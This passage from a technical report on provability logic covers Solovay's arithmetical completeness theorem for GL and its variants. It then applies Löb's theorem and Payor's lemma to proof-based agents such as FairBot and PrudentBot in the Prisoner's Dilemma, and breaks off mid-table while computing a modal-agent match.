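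Suppose □C fails at i. Then C fails at some world j that i reaches, so PA ⊢ Sⱼ → ¬C*. By contraposition PA ⊢ C* → ¬Sⱼ, and D1 and D2 give PA ⊢ □C* → □¬Sⱼ. By (b), Sᵢ implies ¬□¬Sⱼ, so PA ⊢ Sᵢ → ¬□C*.

Since A fails at world 1, PA ⊢ S₁ → ¬A*. If PA proved A*, it would refute S₁, and (d) excludes this. So PA does not prove A*, which completes the proof.

The extra root is necessary because (c) fails at 0. The function h starts there before finding any proof, so S₀ does not imply □¬S₀. If h started at world 1 instead, we could not infer PA ⊢ S₁ → □C* from "□C holds at 1".

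Löb's theorem makes GL arithmetically sound but isn't used in the completeness direction. The corresponding condition on the tree is that no world reaches itself. If a world i ≥ 1 reached itself, Sᵢ would have to imply both □¬Sᵢ and ¬□¬Sᵢ, so PA would refute Sᵢ.

### Three worlds

For example, the formula □(p ∨ q) → (□p ∨ □q) means that if PA proves a disjunction, it proves one of the disjuncts. The formula fails at the root of a three-world tree in which the root, 1, reaches the dead ends 2 and 3, p holds only at 2, and q holds only at 3. Adding a new root, 0, gives four worlds with one sentence each, S₀ to S₃, and the realization is p* = S₂ and q* = S₃.

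Under the assumption S₁, PA can show that the formula fails:

1. □(S₂ ∨ S₃), by (c), since 2 and 3 are the worlds that 1 reaches.
2. ¬□¬S₂ and ¬□¬S₃, by (b).
3. ¬□S₂, because S₂ implies ¬S₃, so □S₂ would imply □¬S₃.
4. ¬□S₃, in the same way.

So PA ⊢ S₁ → ¬A*, and since PA does not refute S₁, it does not prove A*.

In this small case we can work out what the sentences amount to. Worlds 2 and 3 reach nothing, so for them (c) becomes Sᵢ → □⊥. Applying (b) and (c) to the other two worlds yields

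| Where h ends | Equivalent sentence |
|---|---|
| 0 | ¬□□⊥ |
| 1 | □□⊥ ∧ ¬□⊥ |
| 2 or 3 | □⊥ |

PA proves all three equivalences. It also proves that □(S₂ ∨ S₃) is equivalent to □□⊥, and that □S₂ and □S₃ are each equivalent to □⊥. The realization A* is therefore equivalent to □□⊥ → □⊥, which is true although PA does not prove it.

A simpler realization, with p* = G and q* = ¬G for Gödel's sentence G, would have worked for this formula. PA proves G ∨ ¬G but proves neither G nor ¬G. Under this realization, the formula is equivalent to □□⊥, which is false.

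The linearity axiom, □(□p → q) ∨ □(□q ∧ q → p), has no such shortcut, because replacing p and q with closed formulas always gives a theorem of GL. The same four sentences supply a realization that PA does not prove. Let p* be ⊥ and q* be S₃. If S₁ holds, PA cannot refute S₂, which implies that □⊥ is true and S₃ is false, so the first disjunct fails. PA cannot refute S₃ either, and S₃ implies □S₃, so the second disjunct also fails. Unlike closed formulas, the construction can split □⊥ into two incompatible sentences such that PA+1 proves that PA refutes neither of them.

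### Formulas that are always true

The proof for S starts with a formula A that S does not prove. Japaridze and de Jongh first show that some finite tree has a root where A fails and □B → B holds for every boxed subformula □B of A. This root serves as 0, and the construction runs without adding another root.

We now also need the link between the tree and PA at world 0, but only for subformulas of A. The one new case is a formula □C that holds at 0. Since (c) is unavailable there, we use □C → C to conclude that C holds at 0 too, and therefore at every world. So each of S₀, …, Sₙ implies C*. One of them must hold by (a), so PA proves C*, and PA ⊢ □C* by D1.

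Since A fails at 0, PA ⊢ S₀ → ¬A*. But S₀ is true and PA is sound, so A* is false.

The first step of the proof also reduces S to GL. S proves A exactly when GL proves that A follows from the formulas □B → B, where □B ranges over the boxed subformulas of A. Since GL is decidable, S is too. For example, the only boxed subformula of ¬□⊥ is □⊥, and ¬□⊥ follows from □⊥ → ⊥, so S proves ¬□⊥.

The theorems of GL are the modal formulas that PA can prove whatever their letters stand for, so they are the ones a program searching for PA proofs can rely on finding. If we accept that PA is sound, the modal facts we can assert about the program are the theorems of S.

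### Theories that are not Σ1-sound

The proof uses Σ1-soundness only to show that h never moves, and a weaker assumption is enough for that. The theory only needs to have infinite height, meaning that it proves none of the sentences ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on. Suppose h ended at a world i ≥ 1, and the longest chain from i has r steps. PA would then prove that h ends at a world beyond i, and the longest chain from any such world has fewer than r steps. By the reasoning in the example, PA would prove □ʳ⊥, which infinite height rules out.

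If a theory does prove one of these sentences, its height is the smallest n for which it proves □ⁿ⊥. Albert Visser showed in 1981 that for such a theory T, with □ read as provability in T:

T ⊢ A* for every realization * if and only if GL ⊢ □ⁿ⊥ → A.

Solovay's construction also proves completeness for this logic, known as GL + □ⁿ⊥. If GL does not prove □ⁿ⊥ → A, then A fails at the root of a tree whose longest chain has fewer than n steps. If h moved, T would prove □ʳ⊥ for some r < n, contrary to the choice of n.

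For example, Θ (PA with the false axiom □⊥) has height 1 and proves every sentence □φ about its own provability. Its logic is therefore ordinary propositional logic with every boxed formula counted as true. This logic includes all the theorems of GL, as well as formulas such as □p and □p → □q that GL does not prove.

The formulas that are always true depend on more than height. According to Japaridze and de Jongh, Lev Beklemishev completed the following classification in 1989, for theories that contain PA and whose theorems a program can list:

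| Theory T | Always provable in T | Always true |
|---|---|---|
| sound | GL | S |
| Σ1-sound but not sound | GL | D |
| infinite height but not Σ1-sound | GL | GL with ¬□ⁿ⊥ for every n |
| height n | GL + □ⁿ⊥ | GL with □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ and ¬□ⁿ⊥ |

The logics in the last column lack the necessitation rule. D is GL plus ¬□⊥ and all formulas of the form □(□A ∨ □B) → (□A ∨ □B). These added axioms apply reflection only to ⊥ and to disjunctions of boxed formulas, all of which become Σ1 sentences when interpreted in arithmetic. The axioms therefore express roughly as much as Σ1-soundness guarantees.

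Height depends on both the theory and its provability formula. Beklemishev also showed that every consistent theory that is not Σ1-sound has, for each n > 0, a provability formula that gives it height exactly n. So neither the list of theorems nor a test of the proof search on examples determines which row applies.

Japaridze and de Jongh see a drawback in the theorem's generality. PA and the much stronger set theory ZF have the same provability logic (if ZF is Σ1-sound), so GL cannot distinguish them. This is convenient for someone checking an agent, since a derivation in GL remains valid if we read every box as provability in ZF instead of PA.

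A theory's provability logic depends on its underlying logic. Heyting arithmetic (HA) is the version of PA with intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every sentence is true or false. Its provability logic includes □(A ∨ B) → □(A ∨ □B), which GL does not prove. *The Σ_1 Provability Logic of HA* adapts Solovay's function to this theory.

### One realization for all formulas

Solovay's proof builds a new realization for each formula that GL does not prove. A stronger theorem, which Japaridze and de Jongh credit to Artemov, Avron, Boolos, Montagna and Visser, supplies one infinite list of sentences that works for all formulas at once:

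Uniform completeness states that there are sentences σ₀, σ₁, … such that, for every modal formula A, GL ⊢ A if and only if PA ⊢ A*, where * is the realization that assigns σ₀, σ₁, … to the propositional letters.

Sevilla Molina's LessWrong wiki article *Solovay's theorems of arithmetical adequacy for GL* includes this alongside the ordinary theorem. PA proves about these sentences only what it proves about all sentences. For instance, it proves none of σ₀, ¬σ₀, □σ₀ → σ₀ and σ₀ → σ₁. *Provability Interpretation of Propositional and Modal Logics* (2017) uses such a list of sentences to extend completeness from single formulas to conclusions from a possibly infinite set of premises.

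There is no uniform version of the theorem for S, because under any single realization either p* or ¬p* is true, but S proves neither p nor ¬p.

Volodymyr Shavrukov generalized uniform completeness in 1993. Take a set of modal formulas whose members a program can list, and which is closed under derivation in GL. He showed that the set contains exactly what PA proves under some realization if and only if it is consistent and has two further properties:

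- If it contains □A, it contains A.
- If it contains □A ∨ □B, it contains □A or □B.

Both properties are necessary because PA is Σ1-sound, so if it proves □A ∨ □B, it also proves A or B. Shavrukov showed that the two properties together are sufficient. The theorems of GL have both, so uniform completeness follows.

### What the theorem leaves open

A countermodel to A shows that PA fails to prove A* for *some* choice of sentences, which may not be the choice one cares about. No general method can decide whether PA proves A* for a given choice, because when A is the single letter p, A* can be any sentence of arithmetic, and no program can decide which of those PA proves.

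This matters for agents because their actions are particular sentences, and the definitions of those sentences supply further facts. If a modal derivation treats an action as an unrestricted letter and fails, it may have failed only because it left out those facts. If the definitions are modal equations with every unknown inside a box, we can replace the unknowns with their solutions. When the solutions contain no letters, the choice of realization no longer matters, and the table for closed formulas gives an exact answer.

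Several kinds of claims lie outside GL's language altogether:

- **Quantifiers.** GL can express a claim about a particular opponent but not "for every opponent". Japaridze and de Jongh report that results like Solovay's mostly fail for predicate logic.
- **Length and order of proofs.** A box means that a proof exists, of whatever length. GL cannot express that a proof has at most k symbols, or that one proof comes before another.
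- **Unrelated theories.** With one box for each of two theories, the right logic depends on the pair. Japaridze and de Jongh know of several such logics for natural pairs, but of no general classification.

The theories in the tower above PA are an exception to the last point, because we can write "PA+n proves φ" as □(¬□ⁿ⊥ → φ) and still use GL with a single box.

### Later proofs and what they do without

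In 2009, Joseph Shipman asked the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list for important theorems with essentially only one proof. According to Pakhomov's *Solovay's Completeness without Fixed Points* (2017), Giovanni Sambin offered Solovay's theorem as an example.

By then, Dick de Jongh, Marc Jumelet and Franco Montagna had removed the recursion theorem. Their 1991 proof obtains the sentences directly from the diagonal lemma, without defining a function, by writing out the conditions under which Solovay's function would end at each world. This makes it easier to see how much arithmetic is required, and the argument works in theories considerably weaker than PA. Pakhomov still regards their proof as emulating Solovay's approach, since the sentences refer to their own refutability in the same way.

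Henk's *A new perspective on the arithmetical completeness of GL* recasts Solovay's proof in terms of nonstandard models of PA. These models satisfy all of PA's axioms but contain infinitely large numbers as well as the ordinary ones. Henk treats them as the worlds of one enormous Kripke model, in which one world reaches another if the second, along with a formula for truth in it, can be defined inside the first. She then matches each finite tree with a part of this Kripke model. This step still needs Solovay's sentences, and she describes the result as a new perspective more than a new proof.

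Pakhomov's proof is the first to build the sentences without any fixed points. His example is ◇v → (◇u → ◇(v ∧ u)), which is the formula from the three-world tree with v for ¬p and u for ¬q. He needs two incompatible sentences that together amount to □⊥, and he gets them by looking at the smallest code x of a proof of 0 = 1:

- v* is "x exists, and log\*(x) is even".
- u* is "x exists, and log\*(x) is odd".

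Here log\* is a function that grows extremely slowly. Its value at x is the position, counting from 0, of the largest number no greater than x in the sequence 0, 1, 2, 4, 16, 65536, …, where each number after the first is 2 to the power of the previous one.

If PA is consistent, no such x exists and both sentences are false, but PA cannot refute either. To show this, Pakhomov starts with a nonstandard model of PA and applies a theorem about "injecting inconsistencies", which produces another model that agrees with the original up to a chosen infinite number and has its first "proof" of 0 = 1 soon after that number. The value of log\* alternates between even and odd, and keeps each parity for so long that one can choose the number to obtain either. The completeness proof needs PA itself to establish these facts, so most of the technical work is carrying out the model theory in a system that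 proves no more about numbers than PA does.

Pakhomov's proof still depends on self-reference indirectly, because it uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and results of Pavel Pudlák whose proofs rely on the diagonal lemma. It is also less general than Solovay's. Pakhomov proves the theorem for the standard provability formula of PA and expects his method to extend to stronger theories with minor changes, but he leaves open which provability formulas it works for. Solovay's construction is therefore still the better choice for someone with a nonstandard proof search.

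Becker and Sierra Miranda prove the theorem without Kripke semantics. A completeness proof needs something that guarantees that GL does not prove A, and they use a failed proof search instead of a countermodel. The search is a game between a verifier, who tries to build a proof, and a refuter, who tries to block it. Every play of the game ends, so one player has a winning strategy. If GL does not prove A, that player is the refuter, and the plays possible under the winning strategy form a finite tree. Solovay's function can move up this tree as it would a tree of worlds, except that it moves only one level at a time.

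For GL this only gives another proof of the same result, and one can read a Kripke model off the failed search. The method is more useful for ER, a logic with two boxes whose axioms include □₁(□₀A → A), meaning that the second theory proves reflection for the first. No class of Kripke frames characterises ER, since this axiom requires some worlds to reach themselves under □₀'s relation, which Löb's axiom for □₀ forbids. Unlike the game, earlier completeness proofs by Timothy Carlson and by Visser had to use models of a weaker logic or add a topology to the frames.

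### The computer-checked proof

Saitou and Noguchi have formalized Solovay's theorem in Lean. They completed the first version that had no missing steps on 6 April 2025, without any AI-generated code. They know of no earlier computer-checked proof of the arithmetical side of provability logic.

Their main theorem covers any theory T that extends IΣ1 and whose axioms a program can recognise. The formulas that T proves under every realization are exactly those of GL + □ⁿ⊥, where n is the height of T. If the height is infinite, the logic is GL. Solovay's theorem for GL follows for every Σ1-sound T, and they state the case of PA separately in the code. They have also checked the theorem for S, which assumes that T is sound, and the classification of always-true formulas.

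Like the proof above, this one takes a countermodel with a root, obtains the sentences from a diagonal lemma for several formulas at once, and embeds the model in arithmetic. All these theorems are about the standard provability formula. The Lean definitions allow other formulas in a realization, but completeness for any of them needs a new proof. Uniform completeness was still unfinished when Saitou and Noguchi described the project in 2026.

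## Checking a proof that two agents cooperate

Löb's theorem settles what happens when an agent called FairBot plays against a copy of itself.

### FairBot against itself

FairBot cooperates with an opponent X exactly if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Its definition mentions its own code, so it needs the diagonal lemma for formulas with a free variable. Writing FB for FairBot, the lemma gives, for every X,

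PA ⊢ [FB(X) = C] ↔ □[X(FB) = C].

CliqueBot compares its opponent's code with its own. Barasz and colleagues point out that two CliqueBots that use different Gödel numberings defect against each other. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) considers CliqueBot alongside four more flexible agents, including FairBot. When CliqueBot plays any of the four, both defect. FairBot's action depends only on what PA proves about its opponent's behaviour, not on how the opponent's code is written.

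When FairBot plays against itself, two outcomes look possible: both copies find a proof and cooperate, or neither does and both defect. Let h be the sentence [FB(FB) = C]. With FB in place of X, the equivalence above becomes

PA ⊢ h ↔ □h.

So "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" is a Henkin sentence, and Löb's answer to Henkin's question gives the cooperation theorem, PA ⊢ h. FairBot searches for a proof of h, so it finds one and cooperates. Vladimir Slepnev discovered this argument and wrote it up in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues published the argument with his permission in 2014.

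*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the argument but also assumes that the formal system is sound, to get from provable cooperation to actual cooperation. This assumption is harmless but unnecessary, because FairBot cooperates with itself if and only if PA proves h.

The same argument can also prove mutual defection. CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defects if and only if it finds a proof that its opponent defects. When it plays a copy of itself, "CupodBot defects" is a Henkin sentence, equivalent to its own provability. It is therefore provable by Löb's theorem, and both copies defect.

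Duclaux and colleagues used the same reasoning to correct an example by Critch, Dennis and Russell, who had stated that their agent DIMCID cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates. DIMCID defects if it finds a proof that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. Let d be "DIMCID defects" and e be "the opponent defects". Then d is equivalent to □(¬d → e). Since d implies ¬d → e, PA proves □d → □(¬d → e), and therefore □d → d. By Löb's theorem, PA proves d, whatever the opponent does.

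### Two differently written FairBots

The short proof relies on both players being the same program. Barasz and colleagues also give a proof for two separate implementations, FB₁ and FB₂. Let A be [FB₁(FB₂) = C] and B be [FB₂(FB₁) = C].

| Line | PA proves | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □A → B and □B → A | the two programs' definitions |
| 2 | □A ∧ □B → A ∧ B | logic, from 1 |
| 3 | □(A ∧ B) → □A ∧ □B | D1 and D2 |
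| 4 | □(A ∧ B) → A ∧ B | logic, from 2 and 3 |
| 5 | A ∧ B | Löb's theorem, from 4 |

Barasz and colleagues label line 3 a tautology, but propositional logic treats boxed formulas as atoms. The line needs D1 to show that A ∧ B → A is provably provable, and D2 to distribute the box over the implication. Line 5 also needs D3 and the self-referential sentence from the proof of Löb's theorem. The argument uses neither soundness nor consistency.

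The proof also uses only half of each agent's definition, that the agent cooperates *if* it finds the proof it searches for. This lets FairBot cooperate with agents of different designs. One of Oesterheld's examples is the ε-grounded FairBot, which never searches for proofs. With a small probability ε it cooperates outright, and otherwise it runs its opponent's code and copies the result. Let a be "FairBot cooperates" and let b be "the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, whatever its random bits". FairBot's definition gives □b → a, and the other agent's gives a → b. So PA proves □b → b, and Löb's theorem gives b.

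### Searching in different formal systems

Two FairBots can cooperate even if they search for proofs in different theories. Suppose that FB₁ searches in T₁ and FB₂ in T₂, and write □₁ and □₂ for their provability formulas. Barasz and colleagues require a common system contained in both. If that system is PA, two things need checking:

- PA proves what the programs do: □₁B → A and □₂A → B.
- PA proves that its own proofs carry over: □B → □₁B and □A → □₂A.

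Together these give line 1 of the table, where □ still means provability in PA. The other lines follow as before, so PA proves A ∧ B. T₁ and T₂ contain PA, so they prove it too, and both searches succeed.

The two theories can even contradict each other. Barasz and colleagues give the example of one FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1, which has the axiom ¬□⊥, and another that searches in Θ, which has the false axiom □⊥. No consistent theory contains both axioms, but PA is enough to prove cooperation, and both theories contain PA.

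The proof applies Löb's theorem only to PA's box, so □₁ and □₂ need not satisfy D2 or D3. But the second item must be *provable* in PA, not just true. Feferman's predicate holds of exactly the sentences PA proves, yet PA cannot prove in general that a provable sentence satisfies it. If it could, PA would prove its own consistency, because it proves that ⊥ does not satisfy the predicate.

In *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025), Abram Demski objects that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is too sensitive to the choice between PA and PA+1, even for someone who is confident that both are sound. The problem affects some pairs of agents, though not two FairBots. For example, if an opponent cooperates exactly if PA does not prove 0 = 1, a FairBot that searches in PA+1 cooperates with it, but one that searches in PA defects because PA cannot prove ¬□⊥.

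### Why FairBot cannot be exploited

An agent is unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. If PA is sound, X does cooperate, so FairBot is unexploitable.

This argument does not use Löb's theorem, but it does need a limited form of soundness. Levine assumes only that PA proves no falsehoods about what the programs output. For opponents that are ordinary programs, Σ1-soundness is enough, because "X outputs C" is a Σ1 sentence.

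The FairBot that searches in Θ has one of the two properties without the other. It cooperates with a FairBot that searches in PA+1, as we have just seen. But it also cooperates with an agent that cooperates if and only if PA proves 0 = 1. That agent defects, so it exploits the FairBot, which is misled because Θ has □⊥ as an axiom and therefore proves that the agent cooperates.

The two properties also differ in what PA can prove about them. PA proves that FairBot cooperates with itself. The claim that X does not exploit FairBot is equivalent in PA to

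□[X(FB) = C] → [X(FB) = C],

which is reflection for the sentence "X cooperates with FairBot". By Löb's theorem, PA proves this only if it proves that X cooperates. It cannot even prove that DefectBot never exploits FairBot, because that amounts to proving PA's consistency.

Critch, Dennis and Russell left open what happens when a FairBot with a limit on proof length meets a CupodBot with the same limit. Duclaux and colleagues used unexploitability to settle the question. In their proof system, swapping C and D throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. The same swap turns FairBot's code into CupodBot's, so the two agents take opposite actions against each other. FairBot cannot be the one that cooperates, because CupodBot would then be exploiting it. FairBot therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates.

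### A FairBot that stops at a proof of defection

Kreisel showed that the answer to Henkin's question can differ between two formulas that hold of exactly the same sentences. Whether FairBot cooperates can likewise depend on which of two such formulas its definition uses. The example below is original to this report and applies logicians' results on Rosser's predicate, which are about sentences, to agents.

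Suppose FairBot also looks for proofs that its opponent defects while it searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates. If it finds a proof of defection first, it stops and defects. We can call this agent RosserBot, because its search corresponds to Rosser's predicate □ᴿ.

RosserBot looks like an improvement on FairBot. If PA is consistent, their proof searches accept exactly the same sentences, and RosserBot is as unexploitable as FairBot. PA can also prove that RosserBot defects against DefectBot, which it cannot prove about FairBot.

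Let RosserBot play against itself, and let r be "RosserBot cooperates with RosserBot". Then PA ⊢ r ↔ □ᴿr, which has the same form as the equivalence for FairBot. But □ᴿ always lacks D2 or D3, depending on the ordering of proofs, so the proof of Löb's theorem does not work for it.

No other proof can close the gap, because Löb's theorem is false for this kind of search. PA proves that RosserBot cooperates if a proof of r comes first and defects if a proof of ¬r comes first. If Löb's theorem held for this search, PA would therefore prove both r and ¬r.

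Using Löb's theorem for the ordinary box instead would require PA ⊢ □r → r. To prove this, PA would have to rule out an earlier proof of ¬r. PA+1 can do so, and it proves □r → r, but this box stands for provability in PA, so Löb's theorem for PA+1 does not apply.

The equivalence r ↔ □ᴿr does not determine whether RosserBot cooperates with itself, because □ᴿ has both provable and refutable Henkin sentences. RosserBot cooperates with itself only if its particular r is provable, and checking this requires looking at the order of the proofs and how the program refers to itself.

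### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a variant of Löb's theorem that holds under weaker assumptions about the provability formula. Andrew Critch published it in February 2023 in the forum post *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*.

**Payor's lemma.** If PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.

| Line | PA proves | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | logic |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | D1 and D2, from 1 |
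| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | hypothesis |
| 4 | □x → x | logic, from 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | D1, from 4 |
| 6 | x | logic, from 3 and 5 |

Line 4 is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, so we could stop there and cite the theorem. Payor's proof instead uses its own hypothesis a second time, which avoids both D3 and the auxiliary sentence ψ.

The lemma therefore holds for some formulas for which Löb's theorem fails. Feferman's predicate is one, because it satisfies D1 and D2 but not D3. Rosser predicates built from certain orderings of proofs are also examples, because they satisfy D2.

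The same difference appears in Kripke models. Suppose the hypothesis holds at every world, but x fails at a world u. Then □(□x → x) fails at u, so u reaches a world v where □x holds and x fails. By the same reasoning, v reaches a world where x fails, which contradicts □x at v. The argument takes two steps and works on every frame, whereas Löb's axiom needs a transitive frame without infinite chains.

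Critch estimates that a cooperation proof based on the lemma takes roughly 6 lines, compared with 18 for one that starts by proving Löb's theorem. The difference in length matters when the provability formula is new or the proof search has a length limit. If Löb's theorem is already proved, using it to prove that two FairBots cooperate is just as short.

### Agents built on the lemma

Critch applies the lemma to a group. Let A, B and C state that three agents cooperate, and let E be A ∧ B ∧ C. The agents may search in different extensions of PA, and □_E φ means that all three systems prove φ. Each agent cooperates if its own system proves □_E E → E. Taken together, their definitions give

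□_E(□_E E → E) → E,

and Payor's lemma gives E. The lemma applies because □_E satisfies D1 and D2 whenever the three separate boxes do.

If each system adds finitely many axioms to PA, □_E is provability in a single theory, PA plus the disjunction of the three sets of added axioms. For Θ and PA+1, the disjunction is the tautology □⊥ ∨ ¬□⊥, so the theorems they share are exactly those of PA.

In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, also from 2023, Critch reads □E → E as "the group is trustworthy", meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it will. Each member cooperates once it has verified that the group is trustworthy.

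A commenter on the first post worried that the agents would cooperate after proving that E has no proof, since the implication is also true in that case. This cannot happen if the systems are consistent. Such a proof would make the agents cooperate, and PA could verify that it does, which would prove E.

Payor's own post, *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, starts with two agents. In one version, A cooperates if it can prove □A → B, meaning "if I provably cooperate, my opponent cooperates", and B does the same with the roles reversed:

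1. □B → □(□A → B), by D1 and D2, because B implies □A → B.
2. □B → A, from 1 and A's definition.
3. □(□B → A), from 2 by D1.
4. B, from 3 and B's definition.
5. □B, from 4 by D1, and therefore A, from 2.

If B is an ordinary FairBot, the proof is even shorter. B's definition gives □A → B, and D1 gives □(□A → B), so A cooperates. D1 then gives □A, so B cooperates too.

Small changes to the agents change what their proofs need:

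| Agents | Definitions | Conditions used |
|---|---|---|
| Two FairBots | □B → A; □A → B | D1, D2, D3 and a new self-referential sentence |
| An agent that checks A → B, and a FairBot | A ↔ □(A → B); □A → B | D1, D2, D3 |
| An agent that checks □A → B, and a FairBot | □(□A → B) → A; □A → B | D1 |
| Two agents that make this check on each other | □(□A → B) → A; □(□B → A) → B | D1, D2 |
| Critch's group | □_E(□_E E → E) → E | D1, D2 |
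| Three agents that each check "if I provably cooperate, so do the other two" | □(□A → B ∧ C) → A, and likewise for B and C | D1, D2, D3 |
| A group that follows a shared process X | □X → A ∧ B ∧ C; X ↔ □(□X → A ∧ B ∧ C) | D1 |

The second row is CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent"), which Critch, Dennis and Russell introduced in 2022. Its proof requires showing A → □A, meaning that if A cooperates, its cooperation is provable. This step uses D3. Payor considers this requirement a flaw and avoids it by replacing A → B with □A → B.

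The sixth row needs D3 again. Payor's sketch for three agents assumes □C and then reuses the argument for two. That argument applies D1, which is not valid under an assumption, so we need D3 to get from □C to □□C. D1 and D2 alone are not enough. In one counterexample, three worlds form a cycle and each reaches only the next. B defects at the first world, C at the second and A at the third, and the other two agents cooperate at each. All three definitions hold at every world, but there is no world where all three agents cooperate.

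The table also shows which agents can safely use RosserBot's search. The pair in the third row and the group in the last row need only D1, so they cooperate using any formula that passes Kreisel's test, including □ᴿ. The agents that need D1 and D2 cooperate if the ordering of proofs preserves D2.

To be unexploitable, an agent must also cooperate in no other case. Suppose A cooperates exactly when PA proves □A → B, and that A does cooperate. By D1, PA proves □(□A → B), and therefore A. By D1 again, PA proves □A, and therefore B. If PA is sound, B is true. As with FairBot, this last step takes place outside PA.

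These constructions still use self-reference. Payor's lemma needs no new sentence ψ, but A is defined in terms of □A, and writing such an agent requires the diagonal lemma or a quine. Payor noticed while writing his post that the mechanism resembles Löb's theorem, and he uses it to derive the theorem. Given □A → A, let X be a sentence equivalent to □(X → A). D3 gives X → □X, so X implies □A and hence A. Since X → A is now proved, D1 gives □(X → A), which is equivalent to X, and A follows. This derivation again needs D3 and a new self-referential sentence. Payor's lemma avoids both because of its hypothesis, which the agents satisfy by design.

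### Probabilistic versions

Much of the interest in Payor's lemma comes from the hope that it still works when agents are uncertain about each other. Demski argues that Löb's theorem fails in that setting. By the formalized theorem, if □x → x is provable, so is x. But someone can be confident that their belief about x is accurate and still think x improbable.

Distribution (D2) is also an obstacle. It fails if □x means "x has probability at least 0.9", because when φ → ψ and φ both have probability 0.9, the probability of ψ can be as low as 0.8. The proof of Löb's theorem distributes a box over □ψ → φ, which PA has not yet proved at that point. Payor's proof distributes a box only once, in line 2, over an implication that is a truth of logic. That step still works for probabilities, because if x has probability at least 0.9, so does everything x logically implies.

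That leaves D1, which requires a system to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (March 2023), Demski conjectures that some translation of the lemma works in many theories of this kind, but he calls his own theorem very limited evidence for this. In November 2023, *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor’s Lemma* presented a version for one such theory, and with it a form of group cooperation. Its author added a note in October 2024 saying that the framing was somewhat confused and that readers should not take it literally, while standing by some of the core intuitions.

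Critch's agents also need a fixed game in which everyone already knows what counts as cooperating. In his 2025 post, Demski tries to turn the lemma into a general decision procedure, but he does not yet know how to do this for probabilities. LessWrong's *Payor's Lemma* page, last edited in May 2026, still describes the probabilistic generalization as a possibility.

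## Computing what modal agents do to one another

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, the agent that always cooperates, and gets 2 points when it could safely have taken 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid losing that point. PrudentBot makes two proof searches instead of one, so its matches are harder to work out by hand. But FairBot and PrudentBot both belong to a large class, the modal agents, whose matches can be worked out without finding a proof. The outcome of a match between two modal agents is the truth value of a closed formula of GL, which can be computed with a small table.

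### Modal agents and their ranks

Write [X(Z)] for "X cooperates with Z". An agent X is a *modal agent of rank k* if there are modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ of rank less than k and a modal formula φ such that, for every agent Z,

PA ⊢ [X(Z)] ↔ φ([Z(X)], [Z(Y₁)], …, [Z(Yₙ)]).

Every letter of φ must lie inside a box, so X acts only on what is provable about how Z behaves towards X and towards a fixed list of simpler agents. The list is empty at rank 0.

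| Agent | Rank | It cooperates with Z exactly if |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot (CB) | 0 | ⊤ |
| DefectBot (DB) | 0 | ⊥ |
| FairBot (FB) | 0 | □[Z(FB)] |
| PrudentBot (PB) | 1 | □[Z(PB)] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬[Z(DB)]) |

Like FairBot, PrudentBot looks for a PA proof that Z cooperates with it. It also looks for a proof in PA+1 that Z defects against DefectBot, which is why ¬□⊥ appears inside the second box. PrudentBot is unexploitable if PA is sound, for the same reason FairBot is.

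Arbital's *Modal combat*, an encyclopedia article on these agents, prints PrudentBot's formula as a single box around x(PB) ∧ ¬□⊥ → ¬x(DB). Under the usual convention that ∧ binds more tightly than →, the formula inside the box is provable whenever x(PB) is refutable, so PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot. The article also defines rank in two ways, one by reference to simpler agents and one by counting nested boxes. These definitions give different ranks to an agent with the formula □□[Z(X)], which has two nested boxes but refers to no other agent. Barasz and colleagues use the first definition.

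FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, an agent that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues think people object to calling this a fault because they picture CooperateBot as a person. Their counterexample is a common cold. You could stay at home, or go out and infect your friends. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus acts as CooperateBot, and nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by spreading it.

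### Four matches

To compute a match, we give each move a letter and write down the equations from the agents' definitions. If an agent consults a third party, we also need an equation for its opponent's move against that third party. The agents' ranks ensure that this process ends. Every unknown in the resulting system lies inside a box, so by the fixed-point theorem each move is equivalent to a closed formula.

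We can fill in the table from left to right without first finding the formula, because □A holds at n if A holds at every smaller number. We can then read the agent's action from the settled value. If a row contains no "false", PA proves cooperation.

**FairBot against DefectBot.** The equation is [FB(DB)] ↔ □⊥.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot cooperates | false | false | false | false |
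| **FairBot cooperates** | true | false | false | false |

FairBot defects. PA does not prove this, because "FairBot defects" is false at 0, but PA+1 does.

**PrudentBot against FairBot.** PrudentBot's action depends on how FairBot treats DefectBot, which is the row just computed. Let z be [FB(DB)], f be [FB(PB)] and p be [PB(FB)]. Then f ↔ □p, and p ↔ □f ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬z).

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
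| z | true | false | false | false |
| ¬□⊥ → ¬z | true | true | true | true |
| f, FairBot cooperates | true | true | true | true |
| **p, PrudentBot cooperates** | true | true | true | true |

In column 0 both agents cooperate because every boxed formula holds there. Each later column is the same as the one before it, so both agents cooperate in every column, and PA proves that they cooperate.

**PrudentBot against itself.** Now z is [PB(DB)]. By PrudentBot's definition, z is equivalent to □⊥ ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬⊥), which reduces to □⊥. For p = [PB(PB)], the definition gives p ↔ □p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬z).

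| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | true | false | false | false |
| ¬□⊥ → ¬z | true | true | true | true |
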